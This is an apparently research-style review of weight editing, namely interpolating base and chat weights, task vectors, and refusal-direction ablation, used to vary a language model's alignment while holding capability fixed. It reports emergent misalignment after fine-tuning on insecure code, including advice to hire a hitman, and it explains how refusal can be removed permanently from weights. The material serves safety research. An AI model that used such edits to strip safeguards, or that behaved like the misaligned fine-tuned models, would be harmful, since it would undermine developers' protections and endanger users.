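# Varying a language model's alignment by editing its weights while holding capability fixed

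## Why researchers want to change alignment without changing capability

Language models get most of their alignment, the tendency to do what developers and users intend and to avoid harm, from training, but researchers can also change it afterwards by doing arithmetic on a model's weights. Such edits might change alignment without changing capability, which ordinary training seldom does. Researchers need to separate the two to explain why some more capable and better aligned models seem easier to misalign by fine-tuning, the further training that a customer or an attacker gives to a finished model. The cause could be either their alignment or their capability. Comparing released models cannot show which, because the training that aligns a model also makes it better at using what it knows.

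### From base model to chat model

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers and connected to one another. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations, the numbers that the units produce as the model processes a piece of text, change from prompt to prompt.

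In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Developers show it requests with good answers (instruction tuning), train it towards the answers that raters prefer (preference training), and teach it to refuse harmful requests (safety training). A model's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing. Capability means what a model can do when properly prompted. Researchers estimate it from accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

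### Are better aligned models easier to misalign?

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes but didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it advised a user who was tired of their husband to hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training is called emergent misalignment. A model's susceptibility is how much emergent misalignment a given fine-tuning procedure produces in it. Susceptibility rose with capability in these experiments, from almost zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1.

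Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then rated both copies' alignment from 0 to 10. The gap between the two ratings tended to be larger in models with more weights (r = 0.67). Models rated as better aligned beforehand also tended to lose more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), and this held after correcting for model size.

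The link with initial alignment is weaker than it looks. It disappears (r = −0.15) when alignment loss is measured as the gap between the insecure and secure copies. Schreiber and Goldstein note that this suggests well-aligned models lose more under any fine-tuning. Some of the correlation may also arise because a model that starts near the top of a ten-point scale can lose more points than one that starts in the middle.

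The link with size is in doubt too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable rate of bad behaviour. Ministral 3, with 14 billion weights, scored 0.565, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Qwen's score may be so low because of its unusual architecture. In 48 of its 64 layers, the fine-tuning method did not change the part that passes information between words. The trend with size may therefore not be general, and its cause is still unresolved where it does appear.

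### Why comparing base and chat models does not help

The obvious experiment is to fine-tune a base model and the chat model made from it on the same bad data, then see which ends up worse aligned. The two models share the same architecture and pretraining, so they differ only in post-training.

Betley and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After training on code, the base model answered every question with code, even questions about its wishes, so they had to wrap each question in a small web program before they could score the answers. In that format the base model gave more misaligned answers than the chat model, but they advise caution about the numbers because a line of script that pops up an invitation to join a cult, for example, counts as both insecure code and misalignment.

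Schreiber and Goldstein avoided the format problem by asking models to complete sentences, which base and chat models can both do. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the insecure and secure copies was larger in the chat model (3.06 and 4.42 points in two runs) than in the base model (1.34 and 2.29). For Qwen3-30B, the base model had the larger gap in both runs (0.34 and 1.00, against 0.29 and 0.24), though only one of those four figures is statistically distinguishable from zero.

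Even a consistent answer would be hard to interpret, because post-training changes several things at once. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of base and post-trained models. To find where a model stores a fact, they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded which copies pushed the model's verdict towards "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps of the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Post-training also left the activation pattern that separates true statements from false ones largely intact, but it changed the pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

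That gives some hope that knowledge and refusal can be separated, but they aren't separate in practice, since the same comparison found that post-training adds new representations of knowledge which the base model cannot use. Separating them is probably harder in newer models, because capability gains have increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

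These changes could affect susceptibility in at least two ways, which differ in whether alignment or ability is responsible. One is forgetting. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that later fine-tuning may overwrite safety behaviour from post-training, so that the model drifts back towards its pretrained state. A better aligned model would then have more of this behaviour to lose. When they compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the per-question scores correlated at only 0.30 on average. Forgetting may contribute, but the misaligned models did not behave just like the pretrained ones.

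A model's comprehension may also affect how misaligned it becomes. Betley and colleagues found little misalignment in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the users in the training data had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. They suspect that a model picks up the intent behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. A model that reads context better might pick up more of that intent, and its greater capability would then make it more misaligned.

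To tell these apart, researchers need to take models that match in capability but differ in alignment, preferably across several levels, and fine-tune them all in the same way.

### Three ways to edit alignment

The simplest edit mixes the weights of the two models:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ_base + λθ_chat

θ stands for all of a model's weights, and the mixing coefficient λ is the chat model's share. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, setting it to 1 gives the chat model, and values above 1 extrapolate past the chat model in the direction from base to chat.

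Suppose a toy model has three weights, a, b and c. Given a number x, it outputs a·b·x, and the correct answer is 6x. Each request also has a harm score h, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model refuses when c·h exceeds 1. The base weights (a, b, c) are (2, 3, 0), and the chat weights are (3, 2, 4).

| λ | Weights (a, b, c) | Answer to x | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
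| 0 | (2, 3, 0) | 6.00x | 0% |
| 0.25 | (2.25, 2.75, 1) | 6.19x | 0% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5, 2) | 6.25x | 50% |
| 0.75 | (2.75, 2.25, 3) | 6.19x | 67% |
| 1 | (3, 2, 4) | 6.00x | 75% |
| 1.5 | (3.5, 1.5, 6) | 5.25x | 83% |

The mixtures make arithmetic errors, although both original models make none. The weights move in equal steps, but the refusal rate stays at zero for the first quarter of the way, jumps to half, and then rises slowly. Real networks have billions of weights and can change in far more unexpected ways like these.

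A second edit, called task arithmetic, adds or subtracts the difference between two sets of weights. A task vector v is the weights after some fine-tuning minus the weights before it, and the edit is θ′ = θ + s·v, where s sets the size and sign. If v is the chat weights minus the base weights, it is the alignment vector, and adding λ times v to the base model gives the same mixture as before. A narrower v gives a different edit. A safety vector, for example, should contain refusal and little else. In the toy model, the alignment vector is (1, −1, 4), while an ideal safety vector would be (0, 0, 4). Adding any amount of this ideal vector to the base model leaves its arithmetic correct.

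The third edit works on activations. At a given layer, a prompt's activations form a list of numbers h, and researchers can average these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a refusal direction. Scaled to length 1, call it r. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

If the activations are (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), removing the component along that direction leaves (3, 0). Removing the same component from every weight matrix that writes to these activations makes the change permanent.

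### Why a mixture of two networks can work at all

Averaging the weights of two networks usually destroys what both had learned. For example, a small network can subtract y from x using two hidden units. One reads x and passes it on with weight +1, and the other reads y and passes it on with weight −1. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. But if we average the weights of the original and swapped networks, each hidden unit reads half of x and half of y and passes the sum on with weight 0, so the output is always zero.

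In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) count (n!)^L ways to order the units of a network with L hidden layers of n units each, all with identical behaviour. A single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million orderings. Two separately trained networks will almost never have the same one.

Mixing the weights of two networks often works better when the networks share part of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues first set out this idea systematically in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. Then they measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two copies' weights. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error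 of the two ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected when this barrier is close to zero (under 2 percentage points in their experiments).

In all but the smallest network, copies that split at the very start of training failed this test, and their mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies passed if they split later, after 3% of training for a small classifier and after 20% for a larger one, ResNet-50.

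Fine-tuning from common pretrained weights has a similar effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pretrained image networks on new images such as clip art and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two networks that started from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when those networks started from identical random weights. They describe fine-tuning as staying within a basin, a region of low error.

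The measured distances are consistent with this. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart, and two networks trained from scratch were 822 apart. Song and Zheng show that the loss at the midpoint between two networks can exceed the average of their losses by at most (K/8)·d², where d is the distance between them and K limits how sharply the loss curves. For the same K, this bound is about 21 times as large for the networks trained from scratch.

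A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so there is reason to expect a usable path between the two. Neither of these experiments tested this, however. Both used image classifiers, and they mixed models that shared a starting point rather than mixing a model with its own starting point. For text, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports an exception, in which models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can end up in a few separate basins and generalise in different ways.

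The theory also makes an assumption that these edits don't satisfy. *Model Merging* (2026) defines the barrier for two networks with about the same loss, but base and chat models differ by design in the behaviour of interest. A mixture of the two might predict text well and still refuse erratically.

### What an edit must do to count as a dose

A dose of alignment should work like a dose of a drug in a trial, with one thing changing by known amounts. An edit has to meet four conditions for that:

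1. Capability stays flat from one end of the range to the other.
2. Alignment rises steadily with the size of the edit.
3. The models in between are coherent, meaning that they understand prompts and give sensible answers.
4. The models in between resemble those that weaker alignment training would produce.

It is hard to verify that capability has stayed fixed, because a benchmark score also depends on the test's format. Domingues and colleagues use three tests, of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and flag any model that loses more than five points on average while becoming more misaligned. This check makes sense for fine-tuned chat models. But a chat model should score higher than its base model on instruction following even if their knowledge and reasoning are the same, because post-training teaches that skill. A fair test has to give the base model prompts it can use,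 such as prompts that include a few worked answers.

Conversely, a real loss of capability can be mistaken for misalignment. A model that has forgotten a fact gives a false answer, which a judge may count as a hallucination and hence as misalignment. Ministral 3, the most susceptible model in that study, also lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be due to that loss.

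Researchers can't raise alignment steadily unless they agree on what it includes. Refusal is easy to count, but it is only one part of alignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests don't become broadly misaligned. An edit could therefore increase refusal by a controlled amount and leave the rest of alignment unchanged, or change it unpredictably. Models with the same score on a broader measure can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one of eight specific behaviours differed by more than 0.20 on their scale.

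Coherence matters partly because a broken model can look safe. If a model answers a request for bomb instructions with gibberish, the answer harms nobody, and a careless scorer would count it as aligned. Researchers usually discard incoherent answers before scoring, but this can remove many answers. Domingues and colleagues found that the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. The misalignment rate then describes only the remaining answers, which may not be typical.

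Resemblance to a weakly trained model is the hardest of the four conditions to check, and a mixture could meet the other three without it. Training follows a winding path through weight space, and the straight line between the starting and final weights may pass through points where no training run would stop. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that a mixture of two solutions can lie nearer the centre of their basin and generalise better than either. If something similar happens between base and chat weights, a mixture might resist later fine-tuning because of its position in weight space, regardless of how aligned it is. Researchers can test this directly by producing weakly aligned models the ordinary way, either stopping post-training early or penalising the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point, and comparing their behaviour with that of the mixtures.

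## Moving Llama 2 from its base weights to its chat weights

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of mixing base and chat weights, using Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They moved in 20 steps along the straight line from Llama-2-7B, the base model with 7 billion weights, to Llama-2-7B-chat. At each step they gave the model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, including one for a tutorial on creating and spreading computer viruses. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it gave one fixed answer to each request. A program searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the request as a successful attack if it found none.

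Attacks succeeded much less often at the chat end than at the base end, as expected. But the curve was surprisingly flat near the chat end, where mixtures containing a little of the base model refused as reliably as the chat model itself. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could remove Llama 2's refusals, which suggested that any small change to the chat weights might make the model less safe.

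### Prompt formats and refusal keywords

The base end of the line is harder to measure. Post-training teaches a chat model a format with special markers around the user's message and often a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before it. The base model may never have been trained on this format. Plain text, however, differs from the format used in the chat model's post-training. Switching formats partway along the line could itself change the score, so Peng and colleagues tested the whole line twice, once in each format. Attack success was lower at the chat end both times, which means the format alone can't explain the drop.

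In the chat format, however, the program wrongly counted some of the base model's responses as refusals. The model was repeating Llama 2's system prompt, which warns against "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Real refusals can contain the same words. When the chat model refused the virus request, it called the idea "both unethical and illegal".

Base models also produce real refusals. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three of them on 100 harmful requests, again scoring by refusal phrases. They refused 48% on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Some newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining text, but LLaMA 1, whose data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half. Many of its refusals were odd statements that it did not understand or could not help. The refusal rate also depends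 heavily on the prompt. A comment under the post reports that Pythia-12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format and all of them after a system prompt describing a helpful, polite assistant. So even with correct scoring, the model at λ = 0 may already refuse harmful requests, at a rate that depends on the prompt.

Keyword scoring can go wrong in other ways. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a related program that counts harmful-sounding words instead of refusal phrases. A polite refusal containing "harm", "illegal" and "address" gets 30 points, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words gets none. The harm score can therefore fall after a successful attack, because the refusals disappear along with the listed words they contained. Peng and colleagues checked some of their results with LLaMAGuard 2, a language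 model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and found curves of a similar shape. However, they did this only for random changes to the chat model, not for the line from base to chat.

### The safety basin

The random changes were a way of finding out whether the flat region extends in other directions. Peng and colleagues drew a random number for every weight, rescaled the numbers layer by layer, and added them to the chat model in varying amounts:

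f(α) = S(θ + αd̂), where d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

S is the attack success rate, θ the chat weights, d the random numbers and i the layer. The double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares. Rescaling gives the random numbers in each layer the same length as that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 shifts every layer's weights by a tenth of their length. Without rescaling, noise that hardly affects a layer with large weights could wreck one with small weights.

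The paper tests this on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. In all four, refusal held up for small α in either direction, then collapsed almost at once as the magnitude of α grew. The paper calls the safe region a safety basin.

A general breakdown of the model does not fully explain the collapse. On ordinary prompts, Llama 2's text stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, it correctly worked out that a startup spending $8,000 and then half as much had spent $12,000, but it also began writing the virus guide. At α = +0.25, it refused to write the guide but failed to do the sum, saying the question was unclear. At ±0.5, it produced gibberish. These are single examples from one random direction, but they show that even random noise can remove refusal while leaving some ability intact, or impair ability while leaving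 refusal intact.

The basin may be less flat than it looks. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently raised attack success, as did quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory.

Capability seemed to behave differently. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on algebra, American history and foreign policy questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and reported a gradual decline as the noise grew. But algebra scores peaked again at α = 0.2, and foreign policy scores were slightly higher at 0.15 than with no noise.

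The contrast between a sharp drop in safety and a slow one in capability may come from the scoring. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that capability has basins too. They attribute the earlier gradual curve to a score based on the smoothly changing probabilities a model gives to possible answers. When they marked models' written answers right or wrong, the scores stayed flat and then fell. With small amounts of noise, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at exactly 84% on maths. Its coding score fell from 88% to 74% as the noise grew to 0.004 per weight, and reached zero at 0.006.

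A simple threshold could produce much of this. Suppose a model can open its answer only with "Sure" or "I cannot", and a change in the weights smoothly raises the probability of "I cannot" from 40% to 60%. A model that always picks the more likely opening will comply below 50% and refuse above it. If many requests cross 50% at about the same point in the weight change, the attack success rate drops abruptly even though the probabilities change smoothly.

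Refusal is especially prone to this because it depends so much on the opening words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and finds that their predictions differ most in the first few words. Base models also gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started each answer with a refusal. Still, Chen and colleagues think thresholds are only part of the explanation, because noise inside a basin often changed a model's wording while the final answer stayed correct.

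### Does a deeper basin protect a model from fine-tuning?

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues devised a score called VISAGE. It averages the safety margin over random amounts of noise:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], for α spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5

The average leaves out any point where S reaches 100, the worst possible value, so VISAGE measures depth more than width. If one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and another up to α = 0.3, and both then answer everything, both score 100. If the average included the failed points, the models would score 20 and 60. Peng and colleagues leave a separate measure of width to future work.

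They ranked Llama 3 first, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Each model ran with its own system prompt, except Llama 3, which had none and borrowed Llama 2's. The ranking depends on that choice:

| Model | Own system prompt | No system prompt | Llama 2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none exists | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
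| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Mistral scores higher on VISAGE than Vicuna when each model uses its own prompt, but lower when both use the same prompt or none. The score depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so comparing weights alone would require holding the prompt fixed.

The VISAGE score would be most useful if it predicted which models lose their safety under fine-tuning. Without noise, all four models answered 2.5% or fewer of the 520 AdvBench requests, so ordinary testing barely distinguishes them. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only two of them, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. Llama 2 had the higher score and was slightly safer each time on the full set of requests, with attack success rates of 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% against Vicuna's 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7%.

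That is weak evidence, because a random guess would put two models in the right order half the time. Both models were also very unsafe after ten examples. On the shorter list of 80 requests, the rates were 90% and 95%, a difference of four requests. The paper also gives Vicuna's VISAGE score as 73.26 in one place and 77.37 in another, which doesn't change the order but does make the score less certain.

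Later research has sometimes drawn conclusions from VISAGE that go beyond what it measures. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare ways of repairing fine-tuned models. The paper concludes that the best one is more robust to both noise and further adaptation, but VISAGE measures only robustness to noise.

Model size gives another reason to doubt that a wide basin protects against misalignment. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues saw the same trend in Qwen2.5, where the 0.5-billion model had hardly any basin and the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. If wide basins were protective, larger models should be harder to misalign, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results with insecure code weakly suggest the opposite. Resistance to random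 noise and resistance to fine-tuning are probably different properties.

### Direction matters more than distance

This is because fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction from each chat model and found that a small step in that direction destroyed every ability they measured. Random directions almost never match it, because a model with billions of weights can move in so many others.

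Adding noise of 0.003 per weight to a model with 7 billion weights moves it by 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251 units. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still scored at least 90% on safety with that much noise, and its base model is only 26 units away. The measurements don't include the base model's safety, but if that model refuses much less than the chat model, as Llama 2's does, then moving 26 units to the base weights lowers safety more than moving about ten times as far in a random direction. The width of a basin in random directions is therefore a poor guide to how far λ can fall below 1 before refusal fails.

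Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on how much damage any fine-tuning can do, whatever its direction:

p′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here p is a model's average score when noise of size σ is added to its weights, p′ is the same average after fine-tuning, and D is the distance the weights moved. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the theorem guarantees a score of at least 61% after a move of 0.003 units, but only 2% after a move of 0.01. Even gentle, ordinary instruction tuning moved the model 0.25 units. The theorem is sound, and a larger basin improves the guarantee, but at realistic distances the guaranteed score is close to zero. The guarantee also applies only to the average score of many noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not to the fine-tuned model itself.

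In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a chat model's weights could move along the alignment vector, which is the direction from base to chat, while the model still counted as safe. Llama 2 tolerated a shift 13 times as large along this vector as in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. *AsFT* describes the safe region as a narrow corridor along the alignment vector.

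This can be consistent with the path from base to chat, even though moving back from the chat weights eventually reaches the unsafe base model, because their measure takes the largest safe shift in either direction. A model that stays safe far beyond λ = 1 would score well even if a small shift back towards the base weights made it unsafe.

The AsFT method uses the corridor to protect models during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

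loss = task loss + μ‖(I − P)ΔW‖²

ΔW is the change in the weights, P keeps the part of that change that lies along the alignment vector, and μ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only to the rest of the change. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding the penalty lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 35.5% to 6.9% and slightly raised accuracy on the tasks, from 63.1% to 65.6%. When they penalised movement along the alignment vector instead, unsafe answers stayed common.

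This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that the corridor explains why. If the alignment vector is a single direction among billions, nearly all possible movement is in other directions, so the penalty may work mainly by keeping the model close to its starting weights. The reverse penalty would then restrict almost nothing. Testing an equally strong penalty on movement in every direction would help distinguish these explanations.

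Yang and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the alignment vector, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This suggests that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply move the weights back toward the base model. It doesn't show that the harmful direction is special, because most pairs of directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular. A mixture at λ = 0.5 and a chat model that has lost half its refusals to fine-tuning could have the same attack success rate but very different weights.

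Chen and colleagues offer a similar geometric account of emergent misalignment. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in directions derived from Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure code. The model stopped refusing AdvBench requests much sooner along the insecure direction, while its MMLU scores held up about equally well along both. This fits the idea that the model leaves a safety basin while staying inside a capability basin. However, models trained on insecure code usually still refuse such requests, so this test may not capture emergent misalignment.

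### Using λ as a dose

With a step-shaped response, equal changes in λ do not produce equal changes in alignment. Most of the range can yield models that comply with nearly everything or refuse nearly everything, with the intermediate models in a narrow band that a coarse grid could miss. It makes more sense to find where the attack success rate changes, sample closely there, and report each model's measured refusal alongside its λ.

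The flat parts of the curve also need care, because models with the same score can behave differently after further fine-tuning. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of Llama-2-7B to be safe, using between 22,500 and 65,600 examples of preferred answers. Each copy then answered at most one of 100 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the copy with the least safety training answered 53% and the copy with the most answered 15%, with the other two in between. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 33% and 47% in place of the 53% figure. Even so, the extra safety training seems to have made a difference that did not show up in the attack success rate before fine-tuning. Mixtures at λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 might likewise have the same attack success rate but respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

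A smoother measure, such as the average probability that a model opens its answer with a refusal, would help because it could detect changes that leave every final answer the same. It would still measure only refusal, and researchers would need to check it against complete answers, because a model can open with an apology and then comply.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, are a poor test of how aligned a mixture is. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks depend closely on the exact weights they were designed for, and that small random changes to Llama 2's weights could make them much less effective. A mixture with λ slightly below 1 might therefore resist a jailbreak better than the chat model without being any better aligned.

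Peng and colleagues also did not test whether capability stays fixed as the weights move from base to chat. They measured capability only under random noise. Later benchmark sweeps measured it along the line from base to chat weights, but on newer models.

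## Mixing base and chat weights in Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured capability along the line from base to chat weights. They mixed the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, usually at every tenth from λ = 0.1 to 0.9. They wanted to undo some side effects of post-training, chiefly overconfidence, and weren't trying to build models for alignment experiments. But they ran five benchmarks on almost every mixture, so their results can show whether capability stays fixed as λ changes:

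- MMLU-Pro has exam questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each. The prompt includes five worked examples.
- GPQA has graduate-level science questions and no examples.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 kinds of reasoning task and three examples.
- MATH Level 5 has the hardest problems from a collection of school competition questions, and four examples.
- IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, and no examples.

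The first three are multiple choice, and the testing software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. MATH and IFEval require the model to write out an answer.

### Linear and spherical mixing

Hu and colleagues mixed the weights in three ways. One was ordinary linear mixing, which has the drawback that it can shrink the weights. If one model's weights are (1, 0) and the other's are (0, 1), both lists have length 1, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids this by following an arc:

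θ(λ) = [sin((1−λ)Ω) / sin Ω]·θ_base + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω]·θ_chat

Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights. In the example it is 90°, so at the midpoint both factors are 0.71 and the mixture is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

When the angle is small, the arc is almost a straight line and the two methods give almost the same model. That seems to be the case here, since the linear and spherical mixtures for Gemma-3-12B never differ by more than 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro.

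The third method, DARE-TIES, takes the difference between chat and base weights, sets a random part of it to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. In their 2025 preprint, Hu and colleagues kept 90% of the difference. The curves again look much like the linear ones, so the choice of method probably has little effect on the broad trends.

### Knowledge stays nearly flat while written answers improve

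The linear mixtures of Gemma-3-12B gave these scores, in percent:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH Level 5 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 44.0 | 35.8 | 57.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| 0.4 | 44.2 | 35.3 | 60.8 | 39.1 | 41.4 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 34.8 | 62.9 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.2 | 34.1 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 67.7 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 62.5 | 55.9 | 75.1 |
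| 1 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |

Whether capability looks fixed between the base and chat models depends on the benchmark. The chat model scores about the same as the base model or slightly lower on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but more than three times as high on MATH.

The rise in IFEval scores is weak evidence of greater ability. The base model gets no examples and has never learned to treat a prompt as a request, so when asked for 400 words it may just continue the text in some other way. Hu and colleagues use IFEval as their measure of alignment, and it fits part of the usual definition, since a model that follows instructions does what its users intend. If we accept that measure, Gemma's alignment rises fairly steadily while its knowledge stays nearly flat, which is close to what a dose experiment needs. But IFEval covers only part of alignment, because a model can follow formatting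 instructions perfectly and still help someone write a virus.

MATH scores are harder to interpret. The base model's prompt includes four worked solutions that show what an answer should look like, but the model could still fail for reasons other than a lack of mathematical ability. For example, it could copy the brief style of the solutions when a hard problem needs longer working.

The prompt alone can raise or lower a model's score. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on MATH with and without a prompt that encourages slow reasoning, in which the model checks its work and backtracks. Before any further training, the prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 45.9% to 55.2% but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 40.7% to 28.0%. The researchers also had to insert text into the models' answers to enforce the required format, because the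 grading software could otherwise mark correct reasoning as wrong.

Prompting alone therefore moved scores by roughly 10 points in either direction. I don't expect a better prompt to close all of Gemma's 40-point gap, so post-training probably added some skill, even if only at finishing long solutions.

Researchers could give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes solves the problems that the chat model solves reliably, post-training mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

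The hypothesis determines which kind of ability needs to stay fixed. If capable models are easier to misalign because they better understand the intent behind their training data, the multiple-choice tests are closer to the relevant ability, since a model reads training data without writing anything. Even among these tests, BBH rises by 9 points, nearly all of it before λ = 0.6.

Other models fit the pattern less well. Llama 3.1's MMLU-Pro score rises from 32.7% to 37.7% between base and chat, so even its measured knowledge isn't fixed. Qwen2.5-3B has almost the same score at both ends (32.1% and 32.8%) but reaches 37.8% at λ = 0.9, a rise that a comparison of only the two original models would miss.

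### Mixtures that beat both originals

Hu and colleagues see these peaks as the main benefit of mixing. In a dose experiment, however, a capability gain in the intermediate mixtures is as much a problem as a loss, because those mixtures then differ from the base and chat models in capability as well as alignment.

The reported gain grows with model size, from under a point on MMLU-Pro for the smaller Gemma models to more than 4 points for the 12B and 27B models. But this compares the mixture with the chat model, which scores below the base model at those two larger sizes. Compared with the higher-scoring of the two original models, the gain is about 1.9 points for Gemma-3-12B and 2.5 for Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen2.5, the 3B model gains more than the 7B model. A small part of every gain comes from picking the best of many mixtures after seeing their scores.

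They offer a geometric explanation, in which post-training pushes the model into a narrow, overconfident minimum and mixing moves it back towards the broader region around the base weights. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why mixtures should beat both originals. They cite Frankle and colleagues for the claim that a fine-tuned model stays linearly connected to its starting point, but the cited experiments did not test this.

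The gains may not carry over to other kinds of training. Yeom and colleagues mixed the weights of starting models with those of versions trained on their own correct solutions. Compared with the self-trained model alone, mixing lowered MATH accuracy from 49.5% to 48.1% for Qwen3-8B and raised it from 13.5% to 13.7% for Llama-3-8B.

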